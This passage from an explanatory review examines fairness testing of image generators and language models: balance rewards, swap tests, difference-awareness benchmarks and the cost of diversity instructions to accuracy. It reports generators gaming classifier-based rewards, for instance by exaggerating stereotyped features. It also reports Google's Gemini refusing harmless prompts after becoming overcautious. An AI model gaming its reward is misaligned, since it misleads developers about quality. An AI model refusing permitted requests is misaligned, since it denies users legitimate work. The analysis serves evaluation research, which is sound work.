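where $N$ is the number of images and $N_k$ is the number with that label. If the batch contains 15 men and 5 women, each picture of a woman earns 1.10 and each picture of a man earns −1.10. With ten of each, all the rewards are zero. For attributes with more categories, the method subtracts the average across categories so that an even split still earns zero. It then adds the rewards for the three attributes and applies the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

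The reward depends only on the classifiers' labels, so a generator could earn it without treating the groups well. For example, it could show each group equally often but only as tokens. If all the Black women in a batch looked nearly identical, they would count as much as if they varied.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) similarly objects that prompt rewriters that insert groups from fixed templates leave images "culturally tokenistic rather than specific". Its own rewriter draws on about 1,200 hand-selected facts about stereotypes and cultures. In a test with Stable Diffusion, the measures of balance improved for race, gender and age, but face-detection software found 395 fewer faces than with the original prompts. The balance measures count only detected faces. The others could have been small, hidden or malformed, or not in the images at all, and the total doesn't show whether some groups lost more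 faces than others.

A generator could also exaggerate the features that a classifier uses. If the classifier often fails to recognise an Indian engineer in ordinary office clothes but succeeds when she wears a bindi, training would favour pictures with bindis. The number of people labelled Indian would then rise partly because the pictures had become more stereotyped.

Image quality can still fall for some groups. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits the overall change, not the change within each group. The balance reward doesn't penalize a badly drawn hand if the classifier still assigns the rare label to the face.

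Experiments have found this kind of damage with other rewards. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on rewards for human preference and for matching the prompt, separately and in combination. Scores generally rose on the measures closest to the reward, but often fell on others. Every version also produced visible faults, such as duplicated limbs or distorted tennis rackets.

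Automatic quality scores often missed these faults. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had an obvious fault. An aesthetic scorer rated the clean image higher in 84 pairs, fewer than the 101 expected from guessing. The preference scorer HPS did so in 108 pairs and ImageReward in 133. A steady aesthetic score after balance training is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are still well drawn. Adding a quality scorer to the reward could also make the images less balanced, since some scorers give higher scores when non-White people are changed to look White.

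### How independent HoloFair's index is

Chen and colleagues argue that Fair-GRPO avoided gaming because a separate fairness index rose along with the training reward. The index, MGBI, combines two scores:

$$\text{MGBI}=\sqrt{\text{ID}\times \text{CA}_{0.1}} .$$

ID is the geometric mean of the diversity scores for gender, age and race on neutral prompts. $\text{CA}_{0.1}$ repeats the calculation for prompts with one of nine trait words, such as "a poor person" or "a successful person", and takes the 10th percentile of the results, which is close to the worst.

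The second score can detect a failure that doesn't appear with neutral prompts. Of the eight generators in the main comparison, SDXL had the highest ID, 0.82, but the second-lowest $\text{CA}_{0.1}$, 0.29. Its gender score was 0.997 for neutral prompts and 0.24 for "poor". A score of 0.24 corresponds to a split of 96% to 4%, but it doesn't show which gender was in the majority. Swapping "a woman" and "a man" wouldn't show this either, because both prompts specify the gender.

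Fair-GRPO raised the MGBI of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.52 to 0.68. The test prompts were not used in training, so the generator hadn't just learned to balance its outputs for the prompts it was trained on. However, the same classifiers produced the labels for both the reward and the index. The two formulas differ, but both reach their best value when the labels are evenly split. If the generator learned to exaggerate a feature that the classifiers associate with a group, the reward and the index would rise together.

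Chen and colleagues checked the classifiers against human labels. On 518 images from the eight generators, the classifiers got gender, age and race all correct 89.7% of the time. But none of those generators had gone through Fair-GRPO. Training selects images that get the right labels, even by mistake, so the classifiers may be less accurate on the trained generator. The evidence is much too weak to support the claim that no gaming occurred. People could check the classifiers' accuracy on the trained generator by labelling a sample of its output.

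The index can also rise while some results get worse. For "successful", the trained generator's gender score fell from 0.40 to 0.31, which means the less common gender's share dropped from about 8% to 5.5%. Balance by age also fell for that word, though balance by race improved.

The quality results also can't show whether one group's images got worse. Chen and colleagues report prompt match, human preference, aesthetics and realism only as averages over all images. The average aesthetic score fell by 0.03, but a fall of about 0.3 in a group that made up a tenth of the images would produce the same change if the other groups' scores stayed the same.

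Fréchet distance, the measure of realism, improved from 143.3 to 135.1. But the real photographs used for comparison came mainly from collections chosen for their balanced mix of people. Generating a more even mix of people would therefore lower the distance even if no individual image became more realistic.

### Rewarding the best example of each group

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of images according to how well it covers each group. Let $r_d(x_i)$ be the score of image $i$ for category $d$. The value of a set is

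$$G=\sum_d \max_i r_d(x_i) .$$

In the simplest version, an image is credited with how much it raises the best score in a category. If the two highest scores for "Black" are 0.8 and 0.6, the image scoring 0.8 earns 0.2 and the image scoring 0.6 earns nothing.

If each image clearly belongs to one category, and category $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, a set of $k$ images contains it with probability $1-(1-q_d)^k$. The sum of these probabilities is highest when all categories are equally common. A small increase in share adds much more to the sum for a rare category than for a common one. With five images per set, raising a category's share from 3% to 4% increases its chance of appearing by about 4 percentage points, while raising it from 57% to 58% adds less than 0.2 points.

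Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with CLIP as the classifier, then generated 16 images for each of 200 occupation prompts not used in training. They also labelled the images with two classifiers not used in training, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and the face classifier FairFace. The table gives their Fairness Score for five racial categories, where 1 means equal shares. The "count reward" is their version of Fair-GRPO's reward, which uses the same CLIP labels and training prompts as Max@K.

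| Classifier | Used in training | Original generator | Count reward | Max@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yes | 0.423 | 0.479 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 0.286 | 0.385 | 0.644 |
| FairFace | No | 0.494 | 0.561 | 0.771 |

This is a much better check than HoloFair's index, because a trick that exploited only CLIP's errors wouldn't raise the other two scores. It also showed a possible early sign of gaming. When the researchers increased the set size from 5 to 13, CLIP's score rose from 0.664 to 0.703, while FairFace's fell from 0.773 to 0.759 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.642 to 0.629. The differences are small and come from single training runs, but they suggest that the extra reward didn't improve balance further. The researchers used a set size of 5 for these categories.

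Exaggeration could still mislead all three classifiers, because they may rely on the same stereotyped features. Max@K may even reward exaggeration, because once a set contains a recognisable Black person, another image can receive more credit if CLIP scores it as more typical of the category. Fair-GRPO's reward does not do this, because it uses only the assigned label.

Agreement between the classifiers rose after training, which Onoda and colleagues treat as reassuring. More stereotyped faces would also raise agreement, because they are easier to classify. The researchers didn't ask people to evaluate the images, so the study can't show whether the better balance came with exaggerated features.

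The balance is also much weaker within individual occupations. Only 19% of the 200 prompts produced all five racial categories in their 16 images, up from 9% for the original generator. If every occupation had the same mix as the whole collection, about two-thirds of the prompts would have produced all five. So much of the overall balance must come from different occupations leaning towards different groups.

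Training can also worsen the gender balance on new prompts. The generator FLUX.1-dev drew women in 91% of images for a sample of the neutral training prompts but men in 65% of images for occupations. Training on the neutral prompts increased the share of men for those prompts. For occupations, the share of men stayed at 65% with Max@K and rose to 71% with the count reward. Training on occupation prompts improved the gender balance with both methods.

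Average scores for human preference, aesthetics and prompt match rose slightly for Stable Diffusion after Max@K training. But Onoda and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, don't report quality separately for each group, so the training in either study could have made pictures of some groups worse.

To check for all three ways of gaming the reward, a tester could run the same swapped set before and after balance training and compare each group's quality and within-group variety. The tester should also ask people whether the trained generator's pictures look more stereotyped.

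### Which measure detects which failure

The table below compares a swap test with a diversity score from neutral prompts. "Experiment" means that researchers have measured the result in a real system, sometimes only a text model. "Argument" means that the result follows from how the measure works.

| Failure | Diversity score | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts nearly always show one group | Detects it (experiment) | Misses it (argument) |
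| Balance disappears when the prompt adds a trait such as "poor" | Misses it unless the prompts include such traits (experiment) | Misses it if every prompt names the group (argument) |
| Different occupations lean towards different groups | Misses it if pooled, detects it if scored for each prompt (experiment) | Misses it (argument) |
| Pictures of one named group are worse | Misses it (argument) | Detects it if quality is scored fairly (experiment) |
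| The system refuses requests about one group more often | Misses it (argument) | Detects it if refusals count as an outcome (experiment) |
| Naming a group adds stereotyped objects or settings | Misses it (argument) | Detects it if the contents are compared (experiment) |
| Pictures of one named group look too alike | Misses it (argument) | Detects it if within-group variety is measured (experiment) |
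| The generator exaggerates features to satisfy a classifier | Misses it and may rise (argument) | Misses it unless people or another measure assess stereotyping (argument) |
| The system returns one stock picture for every prompt | Detects it with a score of 0 (argument) | Misses it if only gaps are measured (argument) |
| The generator ignores much of the prompt | Misses it and may look varied (experiment) | Can show a small gap (experiment) |

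## When equal outputs conflict with diversity and accuracy

A swap test treats a gap between groups as a possible fault, but some prompts call for different outputs. A man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different lists, and a picture of a wedding in Lagos needn't look like one in Oslo. The tester has to decide which differences count as faults.

### The case for identical treatment

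The simplest rule is to count every difference. Anyone can apply it by changing a word and comparing the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know law, medicine or history, or decide which differences are legitimate, so people who disagree about politics can still agree on the result.

Requiring identical treatment also protects against hidden preferences. Suppose a generator puts White surgeons in modern hospitals and Black surgeons in run-down clinics. If the rule allowed differences that the context justifies, the developer could argue that the pictures reflect unequal hospital funding. Whoever judged that argument might share the assumptions behind the pictures.

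### Prompts that call for different answers

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have applied this rule too widely. Under DiscrimEval, one test they criticise, a model should make the same decision about people who differ only in age, gender or race. That makes sense for a loan application, but the test also covers whether to go on a date with someone, where most people reasonably care about age and gender.

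The law also allows exceptions to equal treatment. US federal law generally prohibits discrimination by religion, but a synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews. A shop that bans headwear can enforce the ban against a job applicant who wears a baseball cap but may have to accommodate one who wears a hijab. Even where no law applies, the same act can mean different things depending on who does it. People who object to cultural appropriation, for example, see a difference between a Lakota tribal member and a White American wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

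Difference awareness is a model's ability to treat groups differently where the context justifies it. Without it, a model can get facts wrong, for example by answering that US military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The model can also underestimate harm. Wang and colleagues argue that falsely calling a Muslim a terrorist is worse than falsely calling an atheist one, because the first repeats a stereotype.

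### Measuring difference awareness

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 language-model fairness benchmarks that existed by July 2024. They classed 32 as rewarding models that ignore group differences. Only three both required a model to recognise group differences and made clear whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

They then built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, occupations, law and asylum. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on a stated value, and cover stereotyped assumptions, harmful statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each benchmark, half the questions call for treating the groups differently and half for treating them the same. The model chooses one group, the other group or no difference.

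For the questions that call for different treatment, let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the number of times it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number of times it sees no difference. For the equal-treatment questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of times it wrongly picks the first or second group. The two measures are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E} .$$

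DiffAware is the share of real differences between groups that the model identifies correctly. CtxtAware falls when the model picks a group although no real difference exists. Both measures are needed. A model that picks a group every time, and always picks correctly when a real difference exists, has a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of 0.5. A model that picks the right group 10 times in 1,000 and otherwise answers that there is no difference has a CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of 0.01.

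Wang and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, the two that did best on existing fairness tests, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models, judged by a general knowledge test, had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. However, ten models are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship.

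Prompts intended to reduce bias nearly always lowered DiffAware in the three larger models tested. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might say that neither gender was. The effect was larger for the normative questions. One of the prompts told the model that the law forbade it to consider any protected characteristic, so a model that stopped distinguishing between groups after that prompt was following instructions. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

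The questions also repeat a smaller number of situations. For example, the 1,000 legal questions that call for different treatment come from 66 scenarios, each worded about 15 ways. The researchers allowed for this in their confidence intervals. A harder problem is that a low score on a normative benchmark may reflect disagreement with its values. Someone who opposes affirmative action would fail the affirmative action benchmark even if they understood which groups are under-represented. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they accept instead of averaging all eight.

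### Whether models lack the ability

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the low scores. A model may be able to recognise a relevant difference, but fall back on the easier rule of equal treatment when it also has to decide, in the same step, what follows from that difference.

To test this, they split each question into two steps. The first prompt described two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: equal liberty for everyone, and the difference principle, under which inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The model had to say which applied, and the second prompt then asked for the answer. The researchers used the four normative benchmarks and ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. They left out the descriptive benchmarks because a wrong answer there might come from missing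 knowledge.

The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, against four other ways of prompting. But Zhang and colleagues also report how often the models were right across both kinds of question, and those figures are less impressive. These are averages over the ten models:

| Benchmark | DiffAware, one step | DiffAware, two steps | All questions correct, one step | All questions correct, two steps |
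|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful statements | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

For affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the models mostly picked a group more often, including when they shouldn't have. Average CtxtAware fell from 61% to 54% on affirmative action and from 81% to 72% on cultural appropriation. On affirmative action, five of the ten models applied the difference principle to every question, although half the questions called for equal treatment.

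The models did improve on the other two benchmarks, but probably not for the proposed reason. When the researchers replaced each model's first-step answer with the wrong one, the models still got 39% and 70% of the questions right, compared with 41% and 73% when they inserted the right one. Because the models improved even with the wrong answer, correctly recognising the difference can't explain much of the gain.

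Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that equal treatment is the default. They looked inside seven open models for units associated with each principle. In six of them, the equal-treatment units were more active than the difference-awareness units on over 70% of questions when the model answered normally. Asking for an unbiased answer can strengthen this tendency. After GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the affirmative action questions, a request to avoid bias and stereotypes cut its DiffAware from 77% to 5%.

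All the models had to answer with a single letter or word, without explaining their reasoning first, so they might do better in ordinary use. The reply shows that the scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions, but it doesn't show that the models treat groups differently in the right cases.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

In the best-known failure of this kind, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app in February 2024 and stopped the app from generating people about three weeks later. Users had found that it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) recount in *FACT-OR-FAIR*.

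Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people for prompts such as football players or someone walking a dog, because its users are all over the world. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and that Google hadn't wanted the model to refuse to show any particular group.

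A diversity score would have missed both failures. It might even have improved, since the tuning probably worked as intended for prompts about dog walkers. A swap test that counted refusals could have caught the second failure if the refusals were uneven across groups, but Google published no refusal rates. The same test could easily have missed the first failure, because that one occurred on prompts that named no group. Finding it requires neutral prompts whose setting limits who could have been there, such as "a German soldier in 1943".

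### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test from 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 labelled by race and 156 by gender. GPT-4o wrote the labels from Wikipedia passages, and two people who checked 100 of the racial entries found about 93% correct. For each group, the researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for a picture of representative people, with and without an instruction to make it diverse. A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial categories.

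The first column below shows the average number of the seven categories that were correctly present or absent. The second shows how many more categories appeared than would be historically accurate.

| Prompt to DALL·E 3 | Categories correct | Extra categories per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone can have this role "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
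| First instruction plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Second instruction plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Each instruction lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Some of the extra categories in the first row may be classifier errors, since one mislabelled face in a crowd adds a category. But the same classifier labelled every picture, so the increase after the instructions is more reliable than the starting level. Accuracy fell less for Stable Diffusion 2, by 3 to 5 points. The gender results include a row with identical figures for both generators, probably a copying error, so the race results are more reliable.

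With the instructions, DALL·E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 55% of cases. Accuracy fell in about two-thirds of those cases, but not in the rest.

In the last two rows, a language model read Wikipedia passages about who took part in the event and added the facts to the prompt. This made the pictures more accurate than with no diversity instruction. Wan and colleagues say the method preserves diversity, but every case in their test is historical, so the results can't show whether the same system would still draw a range of people for "a surgeon".

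Another possible safeguard is to check that a rewritten prompt keeps the user's meaning, as the rewriter in *KG-FairDiff* does. But a check that compares only the wording could accept a historically inaccurate rewrite of "a Viking", because the phrase doesn't state an ethnicity.

*FairImagen* (2025) found a similar problem with roles that men have historically held. FairPrompt, a method that asks for diversity in the prompt, added women to these pictures, while FairImagen's own method kept the people in them mostly male. The paper counts this as a success for FairImagen, but one of its examples is a blacksmith, and that word alone doesn't rule out a woman.

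Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy and an even spread of groups must conflict when both apply to the same questions. If each question has $k$ possible answers and the model gets a share $a$ of them right, the highest possible entropy score is

$$g_k(a)=-\frac{1}{\log k}\left[(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}+a\log a\right] .$$

With four racial groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.31 for evenness, and one right half the time can score at most 0.90. The proof doesn't apply across different kinds of question, so a generator can be accurate about Vikings and varied about dog walkers if it can tell the two apart.

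Huang and colleagues therefore use separate questions for each. Factual questions ask which group has the highest or lowest value for one of 19 US statistics, such as life expectancy or the crime rate. Others ask about an individual, where the group's average shouldn't decide the answer. This division works better for text than for pictures. To test factual accuracy in pictures, they asked for a portrait of a person representing the highest or lowest rate, but a statistic describes a group, and no single portrait can express it. A generator that always drew someone from the group with the highest crime rate would count as accurate on this test, even though its pictures would also be stereotypes.

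### Where consistency and diversity collide

A generator can usually be both consistent and diverse, because the two requirements apply to different prompts. Consistency and diversity can conflict when a developer applies a diversity instruction unevenly.

Suppose a rewriter adds a range of ethnicities to prompts unless they name a minority group. "A Black surgeon" then always produces a Black surgeon, but "a White surgeon" might produce a White one only 55% of the time. The diversity score for "a surgeon" rises, but the swapped prompts differ by 45 percentage points in how often the requested group appears. The developer can remove this conflict by changing the rule to vary only what the user has left open. For "a White surgeon", the rewriter could vary age and gender but not race.

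Cultural detail is harder to assess. Suppose a tester requests pictures of "a Nigerian bride" and "a Scottish bride" and sorts the clothes into categories. If the two sets of pictures share no category, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 1. The generator could reduce it to 0 by putting every bride in the same white dress, but the pictures would then be less useful to many of the people who asked for them.

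A high divergence doesn't prove that the clothes are right either. A generator that stereotyped Nigerian brides by giving them all the same headwrap would still score 1, so the tester also has to check how much the pictures vary within each group and ask people from each country whether they recognise what they see.

### Swaps that shouldn't match

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) had already addressed the same problem in text classifiers. A model that judges whether internet comments are toxic gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, although neither is an insult. But "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" shouldn't get the same score, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual and say that fairness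 shouldn't require equal scores for it.

These pairs are hard to find. As a shortcut, Garg and colleagues focused on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, because most swapped versions of a harmless comment are harmless too. When a comment is toxic only because it attacks one group, naming another group may remove the insult. But a harmless comment that mentions "black power" can become toxic when the swap turns it into "white power".

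They also trained classifiers to give swapped comments similar scores. In one version, they applied this training only to non-toxic comments to protect the asymmetric pairs, but this didn't protect them. The average gap between swapped versions of toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to treat the identity words as almost interchangeable everywhere.

This made the classifier worse at catching toxic comments. When trained on all the comments, it missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart. Asymmetry doesn't explain the other 56 misses, so the damage may extend beyond asymmetric pairs.

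Someone testing an image generator can leave out asymmetric prompts when calculating the gap between groups, preferably choosing which to exclude before seeing any images. But a developer who trains a generator to treat groups alike should still test it on those prompts, because the training may change the images it produces for them even if the developer never trained on them.

### Equal quality, different content

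These cases suggest a compromise: a tester could require equal quality and equal refusal rates but let the content differ within a stated standard. Quality includes whether the requested person appears and whether a factual answer is correct. As in a test for stereotypes, the tester should write the standard in advance, specifying which differences are acceptable and why.

| Swapped prompts | What should match | What may differ |
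|---|---|---|
| A Black surgeon, a White surgeon | Defects, refusals, working conditions | Physical features |
| A Nigerian bride, a Scottish bride | Defects, refusals | Clothes and setting, if people from each country recognise them |
| A job applicant in a baseball cap, one in a hijab | Correctness of the legal advice | The advice |

The compromise handles Gemini's failures well. Refusing one group's harmless prompts would break the rule on refusals, and drawing Asian Nazis would break any sensible standard for historical pictures. The compromise also addresses much of the worry about hidden preferences. The developer who puts Black surgeons in run-down clinics can't invent a justification afterwards, because the standard already requires working conditions to match. Whoever writes the standard may still have preferences, but other people can read the standard and object.

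When a prompt names no group, the standard has to specify who should appear. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets the user choose a target, such as equal shares, the shares in the US or worldwide, or the user's own figures. A language model then splits "a doctor" into prompts such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin". This makes the target explicit, but somebody still has to choose the default for users who don't set one. Every picture also comes from a prompt that names a group, so if the generator draws some groups badly when they are named, it will do so even when the user named none.

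Some cases remain undecided, such as a request for "a Black Viking" for a novel or a joke. Google's account says the product should draw the kind of person the user names, and also that pictures of historical settings should be accurate. Drawing the picture seems right, because the user chose to depart from history. But a museum might want its own image generator to refuse or add a warning, which would produce a refusal gap between Black and White Vikings.

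The rule on refusals also depends on which requests are harmless. If a joke demeans one group but is only silly when told about another, a model may be justified in refusing only the demeaning version. A tester can exclude the joke as asymmetric, but people will disagree about many such exclusions, and a long enough list of them could hide real discrimination.

Writing down a standard doesn't settle a dispute about values either. Two testers could agree on every fact about who teaches at universities and still give opposite answers to the affirmative action questions. Each could publish a clear standard, and the same model would pass one and fail the other.

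The line between quality and content isn't always clear. If a generator shows male surgeons in a detailed operating theatre and female surgeons against a plain wall, the tester could call that a gap in detail, which the compromise forbids, or a difference in setting, which it may allow. This case is easy to judge because a surgeon's gender is no reason to change the setting. The answer is much less clear for a Nigerian and a Scottish wedding, where one picture may be full of guests and patterned cloth and the other may show a couple alone on a hillside.
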